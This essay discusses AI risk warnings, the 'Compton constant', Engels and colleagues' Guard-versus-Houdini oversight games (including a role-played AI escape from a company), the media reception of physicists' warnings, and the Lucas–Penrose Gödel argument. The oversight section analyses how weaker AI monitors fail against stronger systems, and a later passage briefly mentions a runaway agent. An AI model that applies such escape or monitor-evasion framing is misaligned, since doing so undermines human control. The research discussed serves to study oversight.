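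The first version of the paper took this as support for the view that language models learn "literal world models". Critics, including the psychologist Gary Marcus, thought that went too far. Text already contains a lot of geography, and in 2009 psychologists recovered the rough positions of American cities just by counting how often their names appear together. Reading a location out of a model also doesn't prove that the model uses it. The revised version, which a leading machine-learning conference accepted, makes the more modest claim that the models have "basic ingredients of a world model", which is better supported and still interesting.

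Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs), which his student Ziming Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, attracted far more attention. They are named after a 1950s theorem that any continuous function of several variables on a bounded region can be built from addition and continuous functions of one variable. An ordinary network learns a number for each connection and applies a fixed curve at each unit, whereas a KAN learns a curve for each connection. On small scientific problems, Liu's team got higher accuracy with fewer adjustable numbers and could sometimes read a formula off the trained network.

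In *KAN or MLP* (2024), Runpeng Yu and colleagues compared KANs with ordinary networks of the same size or using the same amount of computation. The ordinary networks did better on images, text and sound, and KANs did better only at representing formulas. This counts against the enthusiasts who took KANs for a general replacement. The theorem gives their view little support either, because the curves it guarantees can be too jagged for a network to learn, as Federico Girosi and Tomaso Poggio pointed out in 1989. KANs do look useful for science, which is roughly where one would expect a physicist's group to do well.

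The work closest to his campaigning is *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), written with Omohundro. They propose that people state a safety requirement in a formal language and have a powerful AI produce both a program and a mathematical proof that the program meets the requirement. A small, simple program then checks the proof. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so people could use the AI's program without trusting the AI. They also want chips that run only programs that come with a valid proof.

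This part of the logic is sound. The main objection is that a proof covers only a description of the world, as Andrew Dickson argued at length in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). To prove that a DNA-synthesis machine will never make a dangerous pathogen, someone must first define "dangerous" in terms of molecules, which would take a model of the human body that nobody has. A proof that the machine refuses every sequence on a list would be useful, but safety would then depend on how complete the list is. Tegmark later joined Bengio, Russell and others in writing *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which makes the model of the world an explicit component and allows guarantees that hold only with some probability. This makes clear that the difficulty lies in the model, but does not remove it.

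This record makes him an insider in machine learning. The field's reviewers accept his group's papers, and other researchers test them. Those researchers have also found several of the group's larger claims overstated, as happens with other insiders' work.

### What Arthur Compton is said to have calculated

When Tegmark gave The Guardian his figure of 90% in May 2025, he said he had done calculations like those made before the first nuclear test, Trinity, in July 1945. He wants AI companies to do the same and publish the "Compton constant", the probability that a superintelligence escapes human control. It is named after Arthur Compton, a Nobel-winning physicist and a leader of the American bomb project, who supposedly calculated the odds that the explosion would set fire to the atmosphere.

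The story comes from a magazine article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 after interviewing Compton. She wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had exceeded about three in a million, in a paragraph reproduced in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The Guardian gives his result as slightly less than one in three million. Engels and colleagues, who call the story apocryphal, give less than three in a hundred thousand. The largest of these numbers is 90 times the smallest.

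There may have been no such calculation. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* points out that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, and questions how much of the interview took place. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. In a 1991 interview transcribed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (2015), Bethe added that Compton never saw the calculations that settled the matter.

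Those calculations didn't produce a probability. Edward Teller had suggested in 1942 that an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and release energy. Such a reaction can spread only if fusion heats the air faster than the air radiates energy away. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin compared the two rates and exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure, for instance by assuming that nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they met. They still found that the air would lose energy faster than fusion supplied it. At extreme temperatures the margin fell to a factor of about 1.6, but no bomb then under consideration could have made enough air that hot.

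"Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," Bethe wrote in the 1970s. Just after the war, he had been more guarded, telling a Senate committee, as Time reported, that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". The earlier wording is more defensible, because there is always some chance that an argument for impossibility contains a mistake. American physicists made a mistake of this sort in 1954, when a form of lithium they had thought inert reacted in a hydrogen bomb and made the explosion about two and a half times as powerful as predicted. Any probability given for Trinity would therefore be the chance that Teller and his colleagues had missed something.

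### Calculating the odds for AI

Engels and colleagues propose a way to estimate the equivalent number for AI. They assume that people will use weaker, trusted AI systems to oversee stronger ones, and treat this oversight as a game between a "Guard" and a "Houdini" trying to get past it. Each player gets a rating, as in chess. If the Guard's rating is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, the Guard wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*H* − *G*)/400</sup>). A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in eleven.

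Oversight could also proceed in steps, with a Guard overseeing a slightly stronger system, which then becomes the Guard for a stronger one still. Every step must succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Whether this helps depends on the game. Suppose the target system is 400 points more capable than the first Guard. If the game favours neither side, each of two 200-point steps succeeds 24% of the time, so both succeed less than 6% of the time, which is worse than a single 400-point step. If the game gives Guards a 400-point advantage, a single step succeeds half the time, and two steps both succeed 58% of the time.

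The researchers had language models play four games and projected the best achievable success rate for a 400-point gap in general ability. The rate ranged from 9.4%, in a role-play about an AI escaping from a company, to 51.7%, in a debate game that a judge could win half the time by guessing. The failure rate in the escape game, about 91%, is close to Tegmark's 90%, but The Guardian does not explain how he arrived at his figure. The researchers present their percentages as results about simplified games and call for more realistic games before anyone uses the method to estimate the real risk.

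That caution is justified. The models misbehaved because the researchers had told them to, and the measure of general ability came from a website where people vote for the chatbot answers they prefer. In the escape game, a language model narrated the story and decided who had won, and in the results it gave, stronger models were hardly better at escaping than weaker ones. Applying any of this to superintelligence requires extending the fitted lines far beyond every system tested, and guessing how large the gap will be and whether a failure at one step makes the next more likely.

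The comparison with Trinity has a more basic flaw. Teller's group could exaggerate every danger and still find that the air wouldn't burn, so their uncertainty about nitrogen hardly mattered. The same approach applied to AI would make disaster look nearly certain, while the most favourable assumptions would make it look negligible. Engels and colleagues report estimates across much of that range, from LeCun's negligibly small probability to Amodei's 10–20% and higher. Nuclear physics narrowed the range in the 1940s, but no well-tested theory does so for AI.

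If people face tests at regular intervals, each with the same risk *p* of permanently losing control, then by the paper's formula control has an even chance of lasting ln(1/2) / ln(1 − *p*) intervals. With one test a year, that is 69 years at a risk of 1% and under seven years at 10%. At 90%, people would probably lose control at the first test.

Tegmark's proposal that companies calculate the constant doesn't depend on his own value for it. American safety standards already limit aircraft to fewer than one fatality per 100,000 hours, as his paper puts it, and nuclear reactors to less than one chance in 10,000 a year of core damage. A regulator could likewise refuse to let a company build the machine unless it can defend an upper limit on the risk, which would put the burden of proof on the company. The regulator would have to choose the tests, though, because a company could pick games that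 the Guards win.

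## How were the physicists' warnings received?

Newspapers covered the physicists' warnings extensively, and politicians were still quoting Hawking years after his death. AI researchers disagreed about the warnings from the start. In the largest survey so far, most of them thought AI was more likely to turn out well than badly, but more than a third saw at least a one in ten chance of something as bad as human extinction. By 2026, many of the most prominent warnings came from people who worked or had worked at the companies building the most advanced systems. Their warnings give the physicists some support, but less than it seems, because their views aren't very independent of the physicists' and some of them have money at stake.

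### Were the specialists missing?

Galanos made the most direct study of how the warnings spread, tracing statements from 2014 to 2018 by Hawking, Musk and others like them through the press and into government documents in the EU, the UK and the US. Galanos calls these speakers "expanding experts". The main finding is that AI experts were largely absent from these debates.

A chronology can show that an official document repeats an earlier warning, but not that officials would have written something different if Hawking had kept quiet. Officials may also mention a warning in order to set it aside. In its October 2016 report on AI, the White House discussed superintelligence and concluded that such long-term concerns should have little impact on current policy. To show that specialists were absent, one would have to count everyone whom journalists quoted and officials consulted, including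 people whose remarks weren't dramatic enough for a headline.

Russell is an awkward case for the claim, because he co-wrote the 2014 article with three physicists and is also an author of the standard textbook on AI. Galanos (2023), in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, defines AI specialists as those who do the everyday technical work of advancing AI, such as coding and adjusting software. That definition could perhaps exclude a senior professor, but the finding would then be about programmers and much less interesting. Other specialists also took part, including the AI researcher Joanna Bryson, who gave evidence to the House of Lords committee on AI and to another parliamentary group, as she records on her blog (Bryson, 2018).

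Specialists spoke about the dangers of AI, but other people got the attention. For example, *The Independent* put only Hawking's name in the headline of the 2014 article.

Galanos also interviewed 25 AI specialists in the UK between 2017 and 2019, who complained that hype could harm their research by making people hope for or fear more than the specialists could deliver. But many admitted that they often exaggerated slightly to win funding, so a specialist who plays down the danger isn't necessarily a disinterested judge either. In a later talk, Galanos adds that the specialists belonged to rival camps. Those who worked on symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules, remembered how funding had collapsed after earlier hype and often criticised talk of existential risk. Hinton comes from the other camp, which works on neural networks.

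### Whom did the press quote?

*An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 report from the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in Oxford, analysed eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements and the like. A third of the sources came from industry, nearly twice as many as from universities. According to the Oxford Martin School's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources*, 12% of the articles mentioned Musk.

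These figures cover all AI news, so they don't contradict Galanos, who studied warnings. But they suggest that a British reader at the time came across far more articles about gadgets than about extinction. Nerlich's 200 articles give a different impression because she chose articles that contained the phrase "existential risk".

A second study, the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, covers only academics. The researchers took the 150 most cited AI scholars in each of the UK and the US and counted how often 114 major outlets named them in connection with AI between 1980 and September 2019. Ten people in each country received at least 70% of that country's mentions, while more than half of the scholars had none. Scholars with ties to companies made up 16% of the sample but got nearly 65% of the mentions, about nine times as many per person as the rest. The researchers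 found no significant relation between how often other academics cited scholars and how often the press mentioned them.

The study sampled only AI scholars, so it can't show how Hawking's coverage compared with theirs. It does show that even among these scholars, journalists weren't choosing the people whose work the field used most. One journalist told the researchers that reporters find someone with "a plausible manner" and stick with them for too long. A tabloid reporter described rewriting material that other outlets had published. Such habits would help explain how a few sentences Hawking gave the BBC in 2014 became a lasting part of the discussion of AI's dangers.

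### Hawking in Parliament

In December 2025, more than seven years after Hawking's death, Lord Alton opened a hearing of the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights by reading out Hawking's prediction that AI would "take off on its own" and that humans "would be superseded". Alton said the committee wondered what this implied for the human race. He then turned to two witnesses, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, and Ethan Mollick, a business professor who studies how people use AI (transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2025).

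Asked how worried they were about superintelligence on a scale of one to 10, Yampolskiy said 11 and Mollick said four or five. Mollick added that his five shouldn't discourage the committee from listening to the 11s. Yampolskiy, the technical specialist, was the more worried of the two, so consulting more AI experts, as Galanos recommended, wouldn't necessarily have produced a calmer hearing. Fame also still had some influence. Another member, Sir Desmond Swayne, had just received a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. He had never heard of its author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, but he read out the actor Stephen Fry's praise from the back cover.

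Lawyers have used Hawking's name as well. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states have a legal duty to regulate AI, and claims that "many experts in the field" are warning of an existential threat. Its references include a 2014 *Guardian* headline about Hawking. The claim is true, but Hawking wasn't an expert in AI, and by 2025 the paper could have cited many people who were.

In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the one-sentence statement on extinction that AI researchers and company heads had signed that May. *Taking control* (2023), a paper on policies to prevent extinction, bases its case on the same statement and on remarks by Hinton, Altman and Amodei.

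### What did AI researchers think?

In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" who warned of an AI apocalypse. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) complains that an American think tank had called Musk and Hawking "fear-mongering luddites" and "innovation killers". The term "luddite" suited neither man, since Hawking's 2014 article had described AI's potential benefits as huge and Musk had helped to found OpenAI the month before the award.

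*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* also argues that attacks like this had created a largely false impression that experts disagreed about whether the subject mattered. That goes too far, because Etzioni's poll later that year found real disagreement. He asked 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scholarly society, when superintelligence would be achieved, and 80 of them answered. Dafoe and Russell were right that he hadn't asked about threats, but a quarter of the respondents said "never", while two-thirds said "more than 25 years". Those who said "never" were rejecting a premise of Hawking's argument, whereas the others might only have thought his warning was premature.

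The survey that Dafoe and Russell preferred also had weaknesses. Vincent Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 and described the results in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. One group was the 100 most cited AI researchers, of whom only 29 replied. Two other groups had attended conferences on the theory of AI or on general AI, and probably took superintelligence more seriously than most researchers did. In *AI hype and experts*, Galanos (2019) calls the data behind Bostrom's book "suspicious" in terms of expertise, presumably referring to this survey.

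The 2023 survey, by Katja Grace and colleagues, was much larger, with answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, about 15% of those contacted. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the most famous result, that 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at all tasks. Campaigners less often mention that 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

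The exact percentages are too inconsistent to rely on heavily. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents how likely AI was to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. They asked others how likely people's inability to control AI was to cause those outcomes, and the median was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause them, so the second figure should be no higher than the first. Many respondents were probably expressing a degree of worry rather than calculating a probability.

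A smaller survey suggests that many specialists don't know the argument they are judging. Severin Field questioned 111 AI experts for a paper published in 2025. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for Omohundro's argument about survival and resources. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the argument may make people worry, or people who aren't worried may see no reason to read about it.

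Some specialists worried more about the AI field itself than about its machines. Gebru counted six black people among an estimated 8,500 at a leading AI conference in 2016. In a post that Galanos quotes in the thesis, she wrote that she was worried about "groupthink, insularity and arrogance in the AI community", not about machines taking over the world. If she was right about the groupthink, a poll of that community is less reliable than its size suggests.

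A majority vote couldn't settle whether the physicists were right to speak up. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price, a philosopher, founded the Cambridge centre with Rees and Tallinn, so he has long taken the physicists' side. But the principle is surely right. People would not board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing, even if most engineers expected it to land.

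### Who warns in 2026?

Galanos had complained that outsiders were spreading the alarm. In October 2023, spiked's *AI hysteria is out of control* blamed "the experts themselves". Its example was Ian Hogarth, who chaired the British government's AI task force but had made his career as an entrepreneur and investor. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes the same loose idea of an expert in government, where policymakers defer to an "AI expert community" that mixes computer scientists with technology executives and think-tank researchers.

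In July 2026 more than 1,000 people at technology companies, including Amodei, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter calling on the US government to support a coordinated slowdown in developing the most advanced AI. That September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced he was leaving Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at the company, publicly agreed and put the risk at more than 10% over the next ten years. Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, an AFP report on these warnings, also quotes Russell, who was still warning about AI twelve years after his article with Hawking.

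Some sceptics suspect that the warnings are a sales pitch, since frightening claims make AI look powerful and investors expect both Anthropic and OpenAI to go public soon. Coxon denies this. Origo's *Áram nélkül, éhezve, káoszban* (2026) quotes him as saying that many senior researchers sound more cautious in the press than in private. He is fairly credible on this point because he gave up his job. Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?*, which summarizes an analysis by MIT Technology Review, adds that warning people about your own product is not an obvious way to market it.

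Company heads, however, have a subtler interest in a slowdown that binds everyone. It would let Anthropic be careful without losing its position, and it might stop newcomers from catching up. In 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to halt development if it couldn't control the risks, arguing that less cautious rivals would otherwise dominate. A company could reason this way whether or not it sincerely believed its own warnings.

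The lack of independence matters more than the money. People often take jobs in AI safety because they are already worried, so Hubinger's view isn't representative of AI researchers. The insiders and the physicists also drew on many of the same sources. TRT World's *Contemplating the impact* says Bostrom's ideas inspired both Musk and Hawking. Musk then helped found OpenAI, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. When staff at these companies agree with Hawking, they may partly be repeating an argument that they and he got from the same people.

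They do have some evidence that he lacked, including OpenAI's runaway agent, but that evidence makes them more credible about present systems than about whether a future system could kill everyone.

Specialists still disagree about how dangerous AI is. In *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026), Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that a scientific claim must be possible to prove or disprove, and that otherwise it resembles a religious argument. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that an AI could easily produce a deadly virus, and compares the laboratory work to building with Lego without the instructions.

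In 2014 and 2015 the physicists asked for serious research on the risks of AI, and that request now looks right. The leading companies employ teams to do this research, and few of the people building the technology agree with those who called the request Luddite. But signatures from AI companies, however many there are, can't show that Hawking's more confident predictions were right.

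## Does Gödel's theorem show that minds are not machines?

Gödel's theorem does not rule out that minds are machines. Kurt Gödel's work implies that if a computer program captured all the mathematics people can do, people couldn't prove that the program was free of error. Human minds might still be such a program. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas, and later Penrose, argued from Gödel's result that no such program exists. Each needed a further premise about what people can know, and neither gave good enough reasons to believe it.

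Lucas and Penrose attacked the mechanist thesis, the claim that some computer program could produce exactly the mathematics an idealised human mind can produce. The idealised mind never dies, gets tired or runs out of paper. The thesis concerns only mathematical output, so it could be true even if no program could be conscious or feel emotion.

### What Gödel proved

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules so exact that a computer can check every proof in it. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, which deals with the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its axioms include *x* + 0 = *x* and *x* + S(*y*) = S(*x* + *y*), where S(*y*) means the number after *y*. These are enough to prove that 1 + 1 = 2, since 1 is S(0), 2 is S(S(0)), and S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0) + 0) = S(S(0)).

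A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite, and sound if it proves only true statements. In ordinary logic any statement follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves every statement and is useless. A sound system must be consistent, but a consistent system can still prove false statements.

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that has unlimited memory and follows a fixed, finite list of instructions. Such a machine can work through all the proofs in a formal system and print each theorem. Conversely, for any machine that prints statements, logicians can construct a formal system whose theorems are those statements, so a limit on formal systems is also a limit on programs.

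Gödel published a proof of such a limit in 1931. Applied to Peano arithmetic, his method gives every formula and every proof a code number, which turns questions about proofs into questions about numbers. He could then write an arithmetical sentence, *G*, that is true exactly when Peano arithmetic contains no proof of *G*. If it did contain one, it would also prove that a proof of *G* exists, because checking a particular proof is a finite calculation and Peano arithmetic can do all such calculations. But that contradicts *G*. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can't prove *G*, and *G* is therefore true. Logicians call *G* the system's Gödel sentence, and this result is the central part of the first incompleteness theorem.

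The second theorem follows because Peano arithmetic can reproduce the reasoning in the last paragraph, and so proves "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then *G*". If it also proved "Peano arithmetic is consistent", it would prove *G*, which it can't do if it is consistent. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency.

One can add the consistency of Peano arithmetic as a new axiom. The enlarged system proves *G*, but it is also a formal system, so it has its own Gödel sentence and can't prove its own consistency. Adding its consistency as an axiom gives a third system with the same gap, and so on for ever. One can instead add the axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, this new axiom is false, but the resulting system is still consistent because Peano arithmetic can't disprove the axiom.

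### Lucas's argument

Lucas first presented his argument to the Oxford Philosophical Society in October 1959. In *Minds, machines and Gödel*, Lucas (1961) argues that to be a machine is to be a concrete version of a formal system. So any consistent machine that can do simple arithmetic has a Gödel sentence, which it can't produce as true but which "we can see to be true". He concludes that no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

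The natural response is to give the machine the sentence it lacks. Lucas correctly answered that this makes it a different machine with a different Gödel sentence. I. J. Good, who had written about the ultraintelligent machine, suggested building in an operation that keeps adding Gödel sentences automatically. That machine has a Gödel sentence too, so more must be added at levels beyond the infinitely many that the operation covers. No program can name all these levels. Lucas said in a 1996 talk, *The Gödelian Argument* (published as Lucas 2003), that people don't need a program because they can invent new names by ingenuity. But part of his disagreement with the mechanist is about whether people can always do so.

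Lucas offered a method for showing that he differs in at least one respect from any machine proposed as a model of his mind, but he never claimed that minds are better than machines in every way. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* discusses. Everyone except Lucas can assert it consistently, yet nobody concludes that Lucas has a different kind of mind. The parallel isn't exact, because Whiteley's sentence isn't arithmetic, but it makes Lucas's one point of difference look less impressive.

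### Can people tell which systems are consistent?

The most important objection came from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, when Lucas tried the argument on him in Princeton. Gödel's theorem shows only that a machine's Gödel sentence is true if the machine is consistent, and the machine can prove this conditional statement too. To do better than the machine, Lucas has to know that it is consistent.

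Lucas replied by asking the mechanist to vouch for the machine's consistency. If the mechanist can't, the machine isn't a serious candidate for a mind, because an inconsistent machine can prove any statement. If he can, Lucas knows that the machine is consistent and therefore that its Gödel sentence is true.

Lucas is wrong to place this burden on the mechanist, who can believe that he is some machine without knowing which, and so without being able to vouch for its consistency. If the mechanist does vouch for a particular machine, Lucas has information that the machine lacks. Chalmers points out that a contradiction arises only if a system works out its own consistency unaided, not if it learns this from outside. Someone could give the machine the same assurance as a new axiom, and it would prove the same sentence. Lucas would say that the new axiom made it a different machine, but accepting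 the assurance has changed him too.

Sometimes people have good reason to think a system is consistent. Lucas cites Gerhard Gentzen's proof that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which uses a form of induction that goes beyond the whole numbers. But a program that had this induction principle could produce the proof too, and the principle itself might be open to doubt, as Lucas admits. The logician Gottlob Frege trusted his system until June 1902, when Bertrand Russell wrote to him about a contradiction in it. George Boolos, another logician, thought we might be in the same position with standard set theory.

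No general procedure can pick out the consistent systems. Cheng (2019), in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument*, gives a short proof. Suppose a program could do it. A second program could then use it to go through all the systems and print a true Gödel sentence for each consistent one. Everything the second program prints is true, so its output is consistent, and it must eventually print a Gödel sentence for itself. But it can't print that sentence, so the first program doesn't exist.

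Lucas could say that this limits only programs, and that minds can judge consistency without one. The philosopher Peter Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, uses an example to show how much this assumes. He adds the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, to Peano arithmetic as an axiom. Mathematicians can restate the hypothesis as a claim that every whole number obeys a certain rule, one that a calculation can check for any given number. If some number breaks the rule, a calculation in Peano arithmetic can prove that it does, which contradicts the new axiom. If no number does, the new system is consistent. So anyone who could always tell whether a system is consistent could settle the Riemann Hypothesis and every other problem of that form. No computer can settle them all, so assuming from the start that people have this ability means assuming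 that they aren't computers.

### Penrose's first argument

Penrose learned the details of Gödel's theorem in 1952–53, when he sat in on a logic course as a graduate student in Cambridge. Replying to nine critics in the journal *Psyche*, Penrose (1996) recalls that until then he had been close to what people now call "strong AI", and that the theorem was enough to turn him against it. He defended his version of the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and at much greater length in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

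He works with Turing machines instead of axioms. Suppose that all the computations that act on a single whole number are listed, and write *C*<sub>*q*</sub>(*n*) for computation number *q* acting on *n*. Some of these stop and some run for ever. Let *A* be any sound method for showing that computations run for ever, so that *A*, given *q* and *n*, stops only if *C*<sub>*q*</sub>(*n*) never does. When *q* and *n* are the same number, *A* is itself a computation on one number, so it is on the list, say at number *k*. *C*<sub>*k*</sub>(*k*) is therefore the same computation as *A* acting on (*k*, *k*). If *A* stopped on (*k*, *k*), then *C*<sub>*k*</sub>(*k*) would have to run for ever, which is a contradiction. So *A* never stops on (*k*, *k*), and anyone who knows that *A* is sound can know that *C*<sub>*k*</sub>(*k*) runs for ever, although *A* can't show it.

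Penrose's argument then goes as follows:

1. No program that people can know to be sound captures everything mathematicians can establish.
2. It is implausible that a program captures all this but that people could not know it to be sound.
3. So no program captures it.

This argument is more careful than Lucas's. It doesn't require anyone to judge whether an arbitrary machine is consistent, and it concerns what the whole community of mathematicians could establish in principle, rather than what Lucas or Penrose could.

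The first premise is correct, given reasonable assumptions about knowledge. Chalmers accepts it, Koellner shows how to prove a precise version, and Penrose noticed that none of his nine critics had disputed it. But mechanists can accept it too, by saying that if we are a sound program, we can't tell that the program is sound.

The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the second premise. In its defence, Penrose argues that we could break the program down into axioms and rules and would see that each was correct, because mathematicians wouldn't rely on rules they found fundamentally dubious. He also argues that evolution couldn't have produced such a program, because it would have to handle questions that go beyond standard set theory, and our remote ancestors gained nothing from being able to answer those. He thinks natural selection favoured a general capacity for understanding,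 which he takes to be non-computational.

But a general ability to learn and reason could be useful to hunters, and later to set theorists, whether or not a computer could have it. Penrose thinks a computer couldn't have it because Gödel's theorem would rule out a simple, computational kind of understanding. The theorem would do so only if people could know that this kind of understanding was sound, which is what he was trying to establish.

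### Programs too complicated to vouch for

Putnam, reviewing *Shadows of the Mind*, thought Penrose had overlooked an obvious possibility. Penrose considers programs simple enough for people to grasp fully and programs too long for anyone to write down. A program could fall in between, such as one the length of the New York telephone directory, which people could print and run but not understand well enough to see that it would never output a falsehood.

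Chalmers has a similar objection to the idea of checking the rules one by one. The program might be a simulation of a whole human brain that takes in a mathematical statement and answers yes or no. It wouldn't look like a list of axioms and rules. A theorem of logic guarantees that some system of axioms and rules gives equivalent results, but each "rule" could be about as complicated as the brain simulation itself. We wouldn't be able to tell whether such a rule was valid, which is different from finding it dubious as we would a bad inference.

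Penrose replied that he had never called such a program logically impossible, only very far-fetched, and that people expect to find one only if they already believe that the brain is a computer. That fairly describes many of his opponents, but he was supposed to be giving them a reason to stop believing it. He and they disagree from the start about whether such a program is far-fetched, and Gödel's theorem doesn't help to settle that disagreement.

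Penrose's more interesting reply is about how the program might be created. He accepts that an artificial mathematician could be unimaginably complicated, especially if its builders used neural networks or something like evolution. But the builders would know the procedures that produced it, and Penrose argues that they could use these to work out the corresponding formal system, however complicated.

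Perhaps they could, but this would only let them write the system down, without showing that it is sound. The developers of a neural network know exactly how they trained it, but that knowledge doesn't let them certify that everything it will ever say is true. To close this gap, Penrose needs the robots to have beliefs about their own soundness. This leads to a later argument of his, which is different enough to need separate treatment.

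### Mathematicians make mistakes

Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems, and real mathematicians contradict themselves, so people may be inconsistent machines. In 1879, for example, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map, and nobody found the flaw for 11 years.

Lucas answered that human inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies". When people notice a contradiction they remove it, whereas an inconsistent formal system proves everything, including that 2 and 2 make 5. This argument works against a machine that prints every consequence of its axioms, but not against one that withdraws a claim when it finds an error, or one with a contradiction buried too deep for it to detect. People might be like either of the last two.

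Penrose similarly says that errors can be corrected and that he is concerned with an ideal of what mathematicians could establish given enough time and care. He asks how mere computers could strive for an ideal that lies beyond computation. One answer is that a program can also get closer to the ideal, without ever reaching it, by looking for gaps in its own proofs and retracting the bad ones. Penrose concedes that it may seem "not unreasonable" for real mathematicians to be computational even if their ideal isn't. I think this concession seriously weakens his argument, because he wants to draw a conclusion about the physical brains of real mathematicians.

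He also argued that the possibility of errors doesn't defeat his case, because only a finite set of statements matters to it and it would take a "conspiracy" to stop every computational procedure from removing the false ones. For any finite list, some program does print exactly the true entries. But there may be no way for anyone to tell which program that is, and the argument from Gödel's theorem requires knowing this.

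Penrose also warned that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, "the whole edifice of scientific understanding" would collapse. This seems exaggerated. The logician Solomon Feferman reports in *Penrose's Gödelian argument* that all the mathematics science uses can apparently be done in a system that is consistent as long as Peano arithmetic is. A contradiction in higher set theory would be a serious problem for logicians, but it probably wouldn't undermine engineering or quantum mechanics.

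A better objection to Penrose than human error is that we might be sound without being able to prove it. Chalmers declines to rely on human error because, if it were the only flaw in Penrose's argument, no sound program could match our arithmetic, and we would see the truth of Gödel sentences thanks to being unsound. That would be very strange, and the better objection doesn't imply it.

### What the logicians made of it

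Putnam concluded that all the experts in mathematical logic had long rejected the argument as a fallacy, and that Penrose had mistaken a mathematical error for a philosophical disagreement. Cheng says more mildly that most philosophers and logicians find the arguments of Lucas and Penrose unconvincing, but agree less about what is wrong with them. Penrose complained that his critics simply presumed there must be a flaw somewhere.

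That complaint doesn't apply to Feferman, who thought a computational model of the mind extremely implausible and would have had every reason to welcome a proof. He said the argument did nothing to strengthen his view. He also went through *Shadows of the Mind* page by page and listed its technical errors:

- Penrose credits J. Barkley Rosser with a result that is really Gödel's second theorem.
- He treats a stronger property than consistency, called ω-consistency, as if one could express it in the same simple logical form as consistency, which one can't.
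- He says that adding a consistent system's Gödel sentence to it always gives another consistent system. This fails for Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Adding that system's Gödel sentence amounts to adding that the system is consistent, which implies that Peano arithmetic is consistent too, and contradicts the false axiom.
- He credits Feferman with a theorem of Turing's.

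Feferman thought these errors "should give one pause", and suggested that Penrose's scholarship was thin in areas far from his own field. But he didn't think the errors undermined the argument by themselves, since Penrose could correct them without changing his extended case, though whether that case was sound was a separate question. Penrose accepted the corrections and fixed the most significant error in later printings. He explained that he tends to work alone and learn things second-hand, and asked readers to judge the reasoning on its merits.

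The argument fails because of its premise about unknowable programs, and it would fail even if the book gave every theorem the right name. The book's errors are better evidence of how far to trust Penrose's reports of what logicians have proved.

### What Gödel himself concluded

In a lecture on 26 December 1951, Gödel himself concluded that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are mathematical problems that no human mind could ever solve. These problems concern equations whose solutions must be whole numbers. He allowed that both might be true.

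Suppose the idealised mind proves only truths, and some machine produces exactly what the mind can prove. Then the machine also produces only truths, so by the first theorem there is an arithmetical truth it can't produce. The mind can't prove that truth either, and it can't prove its negation, which is false. So if the mind is a machine, there are arithmetical truths it can never prove.

Lucas is right that Gödel shared his conclusion. Koellner agrees that Gödel was convinced that the mind is not a machine and that human reason can reach every mathematical truth. But Gödel didn't think he had proved either claim. He hoped for a proof once logicians had resolved the paradoxes about concepts that apply to themselves, such as truth. Until then, he accepted that there might be a machine equivalent to the mind, in which case we would mistake our inability to understand our own workings for having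 no limits.

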